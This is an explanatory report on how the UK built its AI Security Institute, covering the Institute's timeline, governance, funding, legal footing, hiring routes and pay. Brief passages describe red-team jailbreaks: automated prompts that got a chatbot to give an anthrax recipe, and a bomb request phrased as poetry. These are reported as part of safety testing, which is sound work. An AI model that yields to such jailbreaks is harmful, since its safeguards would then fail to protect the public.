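# How the UK built an AI research team inside government, from the Frontier AI Taskforce to the AI Security Institute

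## What the UK built between 2023 and 2026

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the UK government. Its staff test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon, and study how to reduce those dangers. The Institute began in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, a small team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It became the AI Safety Institute that November and took its present name in February 2025. By June 2026 it had about 200 staff, over 100 of them researchers and engineers. It is not a regulator, and it cannot require a company to hand over a model.

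### Why a government would employ its own AI researchers

AI companies have their own safety teams, and a government without experts has to rely largely on what those teams report. The company that wants to sell the model then chooses the tests and decides what counts as a pass. In its first progress report (2023), the team, by then renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, warned of companies "marking their own homework" and argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests. Rishi Sunak, the Prime Minister who set up the Taskforce and the Institute, used almost the same phrase three years later in an interview for The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

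The argument holds even if companies are honest. Sunak recalled that at a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind described a pace of progress that surprised even them. Developers who are surprised by their own products can report in good faith and still miss something. A government also has uses for the knowledge that a company does not. The Institute works with the UK's security agencies to prepare for new threats, and it keeps some findings private for that purpose.

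By May 2026 the Institute's staff had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested, The New York Times reported. This is good evidence for outside testing but weaker evidence that the testers must be civil servants, since academics in Italy had also tricked a model into giving bomb-related instructions, by writing the request as poetry. A government can pay outsiders to test models, and the Taskforce did some of this from the start. Its first partners included ARC Evals, a non-profit that assesses catastrophic risks from AI, and Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm. But a government still needs its own people to tell a good test from a bad one, work with secret material, and advise a minister at short notice, because those jobs are hard to contract out.

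Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said in May 2023 that nobody in government could get the technology right, and the Taskforce quoted the remark as a reason to start hiring. A more lasting difficulty is that in-house experts need access to the companies' models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the Institute relies on the companies' goodwill, and that in autumn 2026 it lost its early access to new models for 17 days after the White House intervened. A government team is also not necessarily neutral, because many of the people who understand these models have worked for the companies or invested in them. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who became the Taskforce's chair, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold that stake after taking the job.

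### The basic concepts

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Mythos was a frontier model when Anthropic announced it in April 2026. The company did not release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world.

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. For instance, the Institute's researchers tested models on a 32-step attack on a corporate network, a task that usually takes a skilled human hacker 20 hours. In spring 2026 they found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster.

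*Pre-deployment testing* means evaluating a model before its release, while the developer can still change it or hold it back. The Institute had access to Mythos while the public did not, and it published findings six days after Anthropic's announcement.

*Safeguards* are measures a developer adds to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. If a user asks a chatbot for the ingredients of a biological weapon and it declines, a safeguard has worked. The model may still be able to produce the answer, so testers examine its abilities and its safeguards separately.

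*Red-teaming* is testing by people who act as attackers to find weaknesses. In May 2026 a reporter watched four of the Institute's experts ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually gave them a recipe. The red team passes such results to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that an AI system is safe in a given setting. Suppose a developer wants to show that its chatbot will not help a novice make a pathogen. The developer might argue that the model fails at the hardest laboratory steps and cite an evaluation, then argue that the safeguards block the remaining questions and cite a red-teaming exercise. A critic can then challenge each claim separately, for example by arguing that the evaluation was too easy or that the red team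 had only a day.

### Timeline

- **24 April 2023.** The government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. Foundation models are large AI systems that developers train on massive data sets, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Testing was not yet the main purpose. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* spoke of helping the country to build and adopt safe AI, and the law firm Akin Gump, in *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023), described a plan for "sovereign" British capabilities.
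- **18 June 2023.** The government named Hogarth as chair, according to Reuters' *Tech entrepreneur Hogarth to head UK's AI taskforce* (2023). Safety research now came first in the brief. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* gave the Vaccine Taskforce of the Covid pandemic as the pattern. Some accounts date the Taskforce itself to June, but the announcement came eight weeks earlier.
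- **7 September 2023.** The team became the Frontier AI Taskforce and published its first progress report, covering its first 11 weeks of work. Hogarth stated the mission as building a research team that could evaluate risk at the frontier of AI.
- **1–2 November 2023.** The UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute as the Taskforce's successor. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) records that 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety there, and that 11 countries and the leading companies agreed to work together on safety evaluations.
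- **May 2024.** The Institute published its first technical results, from tests on publicly available models. It found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards, worked on them. It also released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for anyone to use.
- **14 February 2025.** The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute.
- **May 2025.** The Institute set out its research agenda, which the trade body techUK (2025) summarised on 6 May. The subjects included keeping AI systems under meaningful human control and the use of AI to manipulate opinion. The AI Security Institute describes its overall purpose as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI.
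- **Autumn 2025.** Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director. He replaced Oliver Ilott, the founding director, whom DSIT had promoted, as Transformer reported in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.
- **22 July 2026.** A new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moved the Institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister.
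- **August and September 2026.** Henry de Zoete became director and Nate Burnikell chief strategy officer, while Beaumont went back to GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). On 23 September the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung, the chief technology officer, would leave that full-time post at the end of the month for personal reasons.

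The July reorganisation also created an "AI Taskforce", which is unrelated to the Taskforce of 2023. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* gives the new body, chaired by Lord Vallance, the job of driving overall AI strategy for growth and public services. The Institute's website is out of date, as it still named DSIT as the parent department in the autumn. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, reported that the reorganisation spread other parts of AI policy across several departments, so the Institute is now closer to the Prime Minister but further from some of its former colleagues.

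The Institute lost its interim director and its chief technology officer within about six weeks, but the government filled the posts largely with people who had built the organisation. It could do so only because some of them had stayed in or near government for three years. De Zoete had helped to establish the Institute, and the UK government's *Nate Burnikell* biography shows that Burnikell was head of safety in the original Taskforce and later led the Institute's research and evaluation teams. By 30 November de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) were addressing the Prime Minister as the Institute's directors in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Leung stayed on as vice-chair.

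### From one researcher to about 200 staff

According to Hogarth, the department had one frontier AI researcher among roughly 1,500 civil servants when he arrived in June 2023. The researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years' experience in the field and had paused a PhD to join that April.

This claim covers only one department and one narrow speciality. Other parts of government had technical people, including No10 Data Science, a Downing Street team that helped the Taskforce obtain computing power. Hogarth's 2023 wording is safer to repeat than his May 2024 version, which dropped the word "frontier" and said that DSIT had had just one "AI researcher".

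In June 2026, the AI Security Institute had approximately 200 staff across research, engineering, policy, operations, delivery and national security, including over 100 technical staff. The best source for these figures is its recruitment advert from that month, *Director AISI*. They imply roughly one non-technical colleague for each technical one, so the budget for a similar team should cover both.

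Later official documents give no higher figure. In its annual report of 14 July 2026, DSIT (2026) put the technical staff at "over a 100", and the AI Security Institute still gave "over 100" on its home page in October. These figures are minimums, so they don't show whether the team grew between June and October.

Other published staff numbers differ mainly in whom they include. In May 2026 the New York Times reported roughly 100 employees, about half the official total, probably because it counted only technical staff. Some accounts credit the Institute with "hundreds" of technical staff, which no official count supports. "Hundreds" loosely fits the whole organisation, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* uses it that way when it describes growth "from dozens to hundreds of staff".

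The Institute also describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. The claim is plausible, but the Institute's public documents do not include comparable headcounts for other countries.

### The order of the work

A team like this first needs a place in government. A department has to hold the budget and sign the employment contracts, and ministers have to say what the team is for. The team can then hire, under whatever pay and recruitment rules apply there. Its researchers can start with models already on the market, which they can test without permission, and learn how to test before a company trusts them with an unreleased model.

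Once the team has access to unreleased models, it also needs software that runs the same test on one model after another, enough computing power, and an environment secure enough for dangerous tests and a company's confidential material. It needs all three before it can really choose between doing a piece of research itself and paying someone else to do it. Judging the whole effort has to come last, because it requires results and some sign of what developers and ministers did with them.

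The UK followed this order only loosely. By September 2023 the companies had promised the Taskforce deep access to their models, while the Taskforce was still planning to enlarge its research team tenfold. It filled part of the gap with partner organisations and staff on loan. Later steps also helped with earlier ones. For example, the AI Security Institute now offers recruits "priority access to top models".

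## Giving the team a place, a budget and a mandate in government

### A unit inside a department

The Taskforce was a team within DSIT, with no separate legal existence. In September 2023 it described itself as a start-up that "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". DSIT's Permanent Secretary, the department's most senior civil servant, was the Taskforce's accounting officer and so answered personally to Parliament for its use of public money. Its spending went into DSIT's annual accounts and needed the same Treasury approvals as any other DSIT spending. DSIT's ministers answered to Parliament for the Taskforce's work.

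Hogarth, as chair, reported jointly to the Prime Minister and to the Secretary of State who ran DSIT. This gave the team direct access to Downing Street, which was useful because the department was only a few months old. The Institute for Government, a think tank, notes that DSIT at first struggled to exert influence across government. Hogarth did not control the money, which remained the Permanent Secretary's responsibility. Such an arrangement also depends on the Prime Minister's interest, which was unusually strong under Sunak.

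The director, Ollie Ilott, had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office and, before that, the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team. Hogarth, who joked that he was still learning to speak "civil service", needed someone who knew how to get a post approved or a contract signed.

An advisory board linked the team to AI research and to the intelligence agencies. Its first seven members were:

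- Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning
- Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's language model alignment team
- Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ
- Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser
- Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security
- Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising GP who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges
- Matt Clifford, the vice chair, who was also helping to prepare the Bletchley summit

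The three security officials were probably the most valuable members for a new team. Researchers often need someone with secret knowledge to judge whether a model's answer would really help an attacker, and these officials could direct the right people to help.

The Taskforce also used DSIT's ordinary conflict-of-interest policy and the business appointment rules, which restrict the jobs officials can take after they leave. The potential conflicts included Hogarth's former stake in Anthropic and Christiano's role as co-founder of the Alignment Research Center, the parent of the Taskforce's partner ARC Evals. A government that hires from so small a field has to record such ties and keep people out of decisions that affect their own interests.

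### What other designs would have offered

Ministers could have put the researchers somewhere else. The main options differ roughly as follows.

| Design | Speed | Pay | Independence | Access to secrets | Surviving a change of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit in a department (the UK's choice) | Weeks, with no new law | Civil service scales, with exceptions | Low, as ministers set the tasks | Good, through colleagues in the security agencies | Ministers can move or close it without a vote |
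| Arm's-length body | Slow if it needs an Act | Some freedom, if the Treasury agrees | Higher, with its own board | Possible, but it needs its own secure systems | Good if an Act creates it |
| Regulator | Slow, as Parliament must also agree its powers | Often better, if industry fees fund it | High from ministers | Possible, but it needs its own secure systems | Good |
| University institute | Fairly quick, through a grant | University scales, though staff can hold other posts | High, with freedom to publish | Poor | Depends on the grant |
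| Contract with outside firms | Quickest for a single test | Market rates | Doubtful if the firm also works for developers | Only for cleared staff | Ends with the contract |

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making the AI Security Institute an arm's-length body, a public organisation that ministers fund but do not run from day to day. Under this plan, the body would advance the science of evaluation, promote international standards for safety testing, and support outside assessments of developers' safety practices. Because ministers would not run it, its findings would be more credible when they embarrassed a minister.

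The drawback of creating a body by Act of Parliament is that it takes a long time. ARIA, the UK research funding agency that Clifford chaired, needed an Act, and nearly two years passed between its announcement in February 2021 and its formal start in January 2023. On that timetable, a body that ministers announced in April 2023 would have opened in early 2025, long after the Bletchley summit.

ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to make the AI Security Institute a regulator with the authority to enforce safety standards. The Tony Blair Institute opposes this. The dispute is partly about how testers get information from companies. A company may talk more openly to researchers who can't punish it, but those researchers can't compel it to talk if it refuses.

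There was also a practical objection in 2023, because nobody had reliable tests on which to base a legal decision. Even a year later, Ilott and Leung wrote in *Our First Year* that evaluation was "still very much an open science" and stressed that their tests were not safety certificates. A regulator would have needed something close to a certificate from the start.

A university institute would have been freer to publish and to criticise. The *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work* post on the Effective Altruism Forum sets out a more ambitious public laboratory, "Sentinel", loosely modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. It cites Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, as evidence that publicly funded laboratories can do first-rate AI research. But it warns that a public laboratory run in the usual way would fail, and that Sentinel would need strong security to stop dangerous models from leaking.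 Most university departments would find that level of security hard to provide. The Taskforce took one useful feature from the university model by letting Yarin Gal, its research director, keep his post at Oxford.

Outside firms could have started fastest, and the Taskforce used several. But ARC Evals had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on testing their systems, so a government that relied entirely on such partners would have had trouble calling them neutral. It would also have lost their skills when the contracts ended.

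A unit inside a department was the best choice for a team that had to be working within months, because it was the only design that offered both a quick start and easy access to secret material. Its weaknesses were a lack of independence and of protection from ministers, and the government later planned to fix both by law.

### The money

Most of the public funding figures come from announcements and can't be added together to get a yearly budget. The first was the £100 million announced in April 2023, when the Taskforce's job still included work on British AI systems, so not all of it can be counted as money for safety research.

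The next large sum that the government clearly earmarked for the team came three and a half years later. On 23 October 2026 it announced an additional £120 million for the Institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A separate £100 million was for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. The report gives no period for the £120 million, so it is unclear how large an organisation the money could support.

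*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, put the Budget's contribution at £500 million, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years. The £500 million covers the testing of frontier models, but also AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. It may also include the Institute's £120 million, so adding the two could count the same money twice.

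| Date | Announced sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100 million | The Taskforce, including work on British AI systems |
| Last Spending Review before the 2026 Budget | £200 million | Wider AI testing and cyber protection |
| 23 October 2026 | £120 million extra | The Institute |
| Budget, 28 October 2026 | £500 million extra | Wider AI testing and cyber protection |

None of these sums shows what the team spent. Because it was part of DSIT, its spending went into the department's accounts, where outsiders can't easily separate it from the rest. A government setting up a similar team could give it a separate line in the accounts from the first year, so that Parliament could compare the money promised with the money spent.

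### A mandate by instruction and the plan for a law

Ministers set the Institute's tasks. In a 2025 letter on Parliament's website (UK Parliament, *Letter AI Security Institute*), the Secretary of State reported having instructed the Institute to take a leading role in testing models from any source, open or closed. The minister had also launched a team there to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. These substantial changes needed no vote, and a less sympathetic minister could remove tasks in the same way.

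In November 2024 Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to put the Institute on a statutory footing, meaning that an Act of Parliament would set it up. The reasons they gave were that developers would have long-term clarity about how to work with the Institute and that the Institute would gain the "power and independence" it needed. ControlAI says the government again promised a statutory body in its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of proposals for expanding the UK's use of AI.

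An Act could give the Institute independence without power, or power without independence. Parliament could make it independent by giving it fixed duties, its own board and its own accounts, so that a minister could no longer redirect it by letter. The Institute would still have to ask for every model, though, because to give it power Parliament would have to place duties on companies, such as handing over a model before release or reporting a serious incident. If the Institute had powers but was not independent, a minister would control how it used them.

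By spring 2026 ministers were describing a narrower role. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a written answer of 28 April in which the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the UK believed in regulating most AI systems "at the point of use". Under this approach, the regulator for a field such as medicine or broadcasting deals with AI in that field, and the Institute supplies evidence about the risks. When members of the House of Lords pressed for AI legislation on 4 June, a minister pointed to the Regulating for Growth Bill, one of the planned laws the government had listed in the King's Speech in May, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026). The bill would create "sandboxes" in which businesses can try out products under adjusted rules, which is far from what Ilott and Leung had described.

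Pressure for a law grew in the autumn. Speakers at an event in Parliament on 7 September were still calling for the Institute to be given a statutory footing (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*). A week later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, asked for an AI safety law and a new oversight body "with teeth" (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

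The most detailed case came on 18 November in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The MPs praised the Institute's work but listed ten gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of any legal power to get access to models, require incident reports or halt a release. They wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the public and company assessments of a model differ. This is probably their strongest point, because the developer decides what to do when it disagrees with the Institute that a model is dangerous, and better research can't change that.

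The government was not persuaded. On 30 November Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the Institute's help with independent evaluation. He also sought an international agreement through the UK's G20 presidency. On 6 December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory testing in a BBC interview. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), Reynolds argued that most frontier development happens in the United States and China, and that a British law could restrict access to technology from abroad. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reported the same warning about access to the newest models.

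That is a serious argument against placing duties on companies, because a developer could delay its UK launch and the UK has less leverage than a larger market. It does not apply to making the Institute independent, since a company is unlikely to withhold a product because a British research body has its own board and accounts. By early December 2026, two years after Ilott and Leung described the plan, the Institute had neither the power nor the independence.

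### What happened when the department closed

The Institute survived a change of governing party in 2024, then a new Prime Minister and the closure of its parent department, DSIT, in 2026. DSIT had lasted just over three years, according to Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s demise need not be a disaster*, and the Institute for Government has long warned that such reorganisations are "always costly". *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reports that in September 2026 ministers admitted parts of the old department had yet to be reassigned.

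The Institute avoided that uncertainty because the Cabinet Office said where it would move on the day of the announcement. A well-known unit with a clear job is easier to move than an ordinary policy team. But this is only modest evidence that the design is durable, since none of the three prime ministers wanted to close the Institute.

The move changed who oversaw the Institute. Ilott had been DSIT's interim director general for AI since August 2025, and his official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, lists both "AI opportunities" and the Institute among his responsibilities. One official therefore oversaw both the promotion of AI and the testing of its dangers. This can help test results reach the people planning to use the technology, but it also creates pressure to play down bad news.

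The Institute is now part of the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, within the Cabinet Office. According to the UK government, the AI Taskforce of 2026 is in the same office and reports to the Cabinet Secretary and Narayan. The Institute's testers are therefore still close to the officials who promote AI. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that Ilott moved to that office to lead the Taskforce.

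Parliament's scrutiny of the Institute became more awkward. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to de Zoete on 7 September, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), complained that the committee had asked to meet the Institute almost two months earlier and had only just received a reply. The Institute had then offered a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," Byrne wrote.

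The delay coincided with the reorganisation and the change of director, which may explain some of it. But there is also a structural mismatch, because Byrne's committee examines the business department and the Institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office. An Act could fix this by requiring the Institute to report to Parliament each year and naming who must answer for it.

### Two leaders with equal standing

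In June 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised for a Director and a Chief Research Officer who would run it as equals and share responsibility for its strategy, delivery and reputation. The Director would lead on policy, national security and operations, and the Chief Research Officer on scientific direction, technical capability and research impact.

The requirements show why it wanted two people. A Director needed experience of running a complex organisation under public scrutiny, but on AI it was enough to be able to learn quickly. The AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer* advert asked for "a significant body of research work in frontier AI" and made that person personally accountable for the Institute's scientific and technical impact. Few people could do both jobs well. A career official in sole charge might not notice when a test was badly designed, and a scientist in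 sole charge could lose months to budgets and ministerial briefings. Equal rank makes it harder for one side to overrule the other, but it also risks deadlock, so a team that copies this model should decide in advance who settles disagreements.

The Institute had a similar structure before, with Ilott as director and Jade Leung as chief technology officer. In August 2025, Ilott moved to a more senior role and Leung also became the Prime Minister's AI adviser. According to the government notice *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025), Leung split her time between Downing Street and the Institute and reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Secretary of State. Her appointment was good for the Institute's influence, but the two changes left it with a part-time technical leader and an interim director during what it later called a period of rapid growth. The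 new structure was probably meant to put two full-time people back in charge.

The August appointments only partly matched the plan. De Zoete, a former technology founder who had advised the government on AI, became Director. Burnikell became chief strategy officer, a title that does not appear in the June adverts. The Institute had also advertised for a Chief Research Officer, but UKTN reported no appointment to that post.

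Burnikell came closest to filling the gap, since he had set the Institute's research strategy and led its technical teams. But his UK government biography describes a civil service career and lists no research record of the kind the advert required.

Leung's move to vice-chair made the gap more serious, because it leaves the Institute without a publicly named senior scientist who is accountable for its research and has the rank to overrule a Director on a scientific question. The Cabinet Office announced that she would also advise the 2026 AI Taskforce on security and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

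## Recruiting and paying specialists under civil service rules

### Hiring by personal approach

In July 2023 the Taskforce's chair, Hogarth, and its only researcher, Rajkumar, did the hiring themselves. Hogarth knew the AI companies as an investor, while Rajkumar knew the research field and also advised Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State. Hogarth recalled in *AI Safety Institute* (2024) that one candidate told them they might get some good people but doubted they would ever get someone like Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Seven months later, Hogarth announced that Irving was joining as a research director.

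Personal recruitment suited this market because a researcher with several good offers is unlikely to read government job adverts. On a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, Hogarth found that AI researchers had also been urging people in their networks, unprompted by the Taskforce, to join it.

By October 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce described recruitment as its hardest challenge. Pay for machine learning researchers had "ballooned", and the leading companies also offered prestige and the chance to learn from the field's best people. The team answered, "We can’t compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission". The Taskforce would be the first team of its kind inside a G7 government.

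This persuaded some people who could have earned far more elsewhere. According to TIME's *Jade Leung*, Leung took a big pay cut to leave OpenAI that October because she wanted a body that represented the public to decide how AI is governed. Irving argued in *Why I joined AISI* that coordination on AI was important and under-resourced.

The appeal to mission also attracts applicants who already think the risks are serious. Several of the first recruits came from organisations set up to study those risks, such as Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. They had the right skills, but a team that recruits this way should include someone willing to argue that a risk is small.

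The Taskforce took on people who would not leave their jobs part-time or temporarily. Gal kept his Oxford post. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, helped plan the research programme before the Bletchley summit. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, the founders of the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, came on secondment to develop tests of AI's social effects. Partner organisations also supplied expertise.

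Temporary arrangements let specialists join without giving up a career for a team that may not last, but these recruits soon leave. By February 2024 Krueger had returned to academia after six months. Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in the social harms of AI whose arrival the Taskforce had announced only in October, had also left, partly to concentrate on other projects. Neither departure did serious damage, because the Taskforce had needed help quickly to prepare for the summit and afterwards wanted fewer priorities and a permanent core. But a new team shouldn't rely on well-known temporary recruits for its long-term capacity.

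### Years of experience as a measure of progress

The Taskforce used the total years of frontier AI experience in its research team as an unusual measure of progress. The total rose from three years in June 2023, all of them Rajkumar's, to 50 after 11 weeks and 150 by the end of October. By January 2024 it was 168, and Hogarth was calling it the team's "core KPI" (key performance indicator).

The measure has advantages over a headcount, because hiring new graduates barely raises it and it falls when a senior person leaves. It also suited the department's problem in 2023, which was that hardly anyone there had worked on these models.

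But a few senior hires can raise the team's total experience a lot. Irving had eight years in machine learning when he joined, nearly three times as many as Rajkumar. The total rose by 18 years from November to January, which two or three people of Irving's seniority could have supplied. It also grows when nobody joins, because a team of 23 gains almost four years of experience every two months.

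None of the three progress reports that used the measure defined "frontier AI experience", and they also didn't explain whether a professor who came in one day a week counted in full. A minister's answer on Parallel Parliament, probably from autumn 2023, gave the number of Taskforce researchers as 14. If those 14 people had the 150 years of experience that the Taskforce reported in October, they averaged nearly 11 years each. By early 2024 the team had grown by nine people but the total by only 18 years, so the average had fallen to about seven. The later recruits may have been younger, senior people may have left, or the Taskforce may have counted part-timers and secondees in one figure but not the other.

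A more basic problem is that the measure doesn't reflect what the team needs. A security engineer who could protect a test environment, or a biologist who could judge a model's advice about a virus, might have no frontier AI experience. When the Taskforce announced in October 2023 that it had "tripled the capacity" of its research team, its evidence was that its researchers' combined years of experience had tripled, which is little guide to how many tests the team could run. In its fourth progress report, in May 2024, the Institute gave a headcount but no figure for years of experience.

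### The headcount and the target for 2024

| Date | Number | Who is counted | Total experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | Frontier AI researchers in DSIT | 3 years |
| Autumn 2023 | 14 | Taskforce researchers | 50 years in September, 150 in October |
| February 2024 | 23 | Technical researchers | 168 years |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | Technical researchers | Not given |
| June 2026 | Over 100 | Technical staff | Not given |

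In February 2024 Hogarth set a target of 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of the year. The Institute had passed that number by June 2026 at the latest, but its published figures do not show whether it did so on time. The team grew by about two people a month from February to May 2024, and would then have needed to grow by nearly three a month to reach 50 by December.

The category also changed from "technical researchers" in 2024 to "technical staff", which can include software engineers and others who might not have counted as researchers. The increase from 23 to over 100 therefore probably overstates the growth in researchers, though the team clearly became several times larger.

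In May 2024 the Institute announced an office in San Francisco, partly to work more closely with the US government and partly to hire people who would not move to London. It said job adverts for the office would follow soon. Two years later, its careers page listed workplaces in London and six other UK cities, but not San Francisco. The idea was sensible, because many of the people the Institute wanted lived around the Bay Area, and Irving later left to move back there.

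### The legal route into the civil service

Hogarth and Rajkumar could not simply offer a job to a researcher they had persuaded to come. Section 10 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires the civil service to appoint people on merit after a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, publishes the Recruitment Principles that departments must follow. In practice, a department advertises the post, assesses every applicant against the same criteria and appoints the best one.

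Section 12 of the Act allows the Civil Service Commission to exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. The Commission's *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024) lists ten permitted exceptions, including temporary appointments, secondments and highly specialist skills. Appointments by exception made up 4,498 of 60,544 civil service appointments in 2024–25, or about 7% (Civil Service Commission, 2025).

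The job's seniority and pay determine who approves an exception. A department can approve one itself for jobs below Pay Band 2 of the senior civil service, the level of a typical director, and these appointments can usually last up to two years. It needs the Commission's approval in advance if either the job or the salary is at that level or above. Hiring AI specialists therefore involves an unusual amount of paperwork, because an engineer who manages nobody can earn as much as a director. The department also has to go back to the Commission to extend one of these highly paid appointments.

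DSIT used this route for the Institute from early on. Across the whole department, it made 13 appointments by exception in July 2024 and three more in August. DSIT said in its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request that many of the recent appointees were technical staff for the Institute.

Approval case by case was too slow for a team that wanted to hire dozens of people. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), AI specialists normally expect to go from application to first day in one week. From 2024 the Commission and the Institute piloted "class approvals", which work as follows:

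1. The department makes one business case for a whole type of job. DSIT argued that the Institute had an urgent task and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills.
2. The Commission sets conditions on the kind of role and on how the Institute chooses people, including technical and behavioural interviews.
3. The Institute makes offers to people who meet the conditions, without asking about each one.
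4. It reports every appointment to the Commission, which checks that the Institute kept to the conditions and publishes the highly paid appointments.

The Commission at first allowed only a small number of appointments and raised the limit as the Institute's reporting improved. It has since offered class approvals to other organisations. Class approval removes the wait for permission, but the Institute still needs time to assess candidates. Technical candidates face one or two skills assessments and then two to four interviews, so the Institute is unlikely to hire many people in a week.

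The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* lists 15 Institute appointments made this way for April to September 2025, all temporary and for 24 months. Six have a notification date of 24 October, after that period, so a strict count for the six months would be nine.

Those 15 people include a head of alignment, a chief information security officer and several software and research engineers. Most are clearly not directors, so they are probably on the list because of their salaries. The list omits anyone below the pay threshold and names the Commission withheld for confidentiality, so the Institute made at least 15 appointments by exception.

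The other 18 appointments on the list were all secondments, so the Institute made all of the temporary appointments. The exception for temporary appointments requires an urgent or short-term need, but does not require the appointee to have rare skills. Such a need was easy to show in 2023, when the team was weeks old and a summit was approaching. It gets harder to show each year, because a permanent organisation that keeps hiring research engineers has an ongoing need for them. The exception for highly specialist skills looks like a better fit, but neither the Commission nor the Institute has explained why the temporary exception was used instead.

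The Institute also recruits by ordinary open competition, and has advertised for research scientists at several levels this way. A new team could reasonably start by hiring under exceptions to open competition, then switch to open competition for the jobs it fills repeatedly once it knows what a good candidate looks like.

### What the Institute pays

The Institute could not have hired most of the people it wanted on civil service pay scales. It therefore pays technical staff a normal civil service base salary plus a technical talent allowance, which they can spend on anything.

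The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a 2026 advert for researchers on the control of AI agents, gives the full range, from £65,000 at Level 3 to £145,000 at Level 7. At the bottom of Level 5 a recruit earns £105,000:

- Base salary: £61,620
- Technical allowance: £43,380
- Employer pension contribution, at 28.97% of the base: about £17,850

A candidate who applied the pension rate to the whole £105,000 would expect about £30,400, which is over £12,500 too much. The AI Security Institute has made the same mistake in its *Research Scientist, AISI* advert, where the standard text gives a pension contribution of £24,624 on a salary of £85,000, or 28.97% of the total. Under the base-only rule on the Institute's careers page, the contribution would be about £12,300. A team that pays by allowance should correct this kind of template before a candidate discovers the difference at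 the offer stage.

The research scientist advert appeared after the Institute changed its name in February 2025. It probably predates the 2026 advert, because its base salaries are lower. The two adverts compare as follows.

| Level | Total pay in both adverts | Base in the earlier advert | Base in 2026 | Rise in base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £47,355 | 11% |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £61,620 | 10% |
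| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | 8% |

Total pay did not change, because the Institute cut the allowance by the same amount as it raised the base. The pay bands date back to at least late 2023, when the Institute's first adverts offered £85,000 to £135,000, as The Stack's *Britain wants Talent* reported. One advert, for a safeguards lead, combined a base of £54,710 with an allowance of £50,290 to £80,290.

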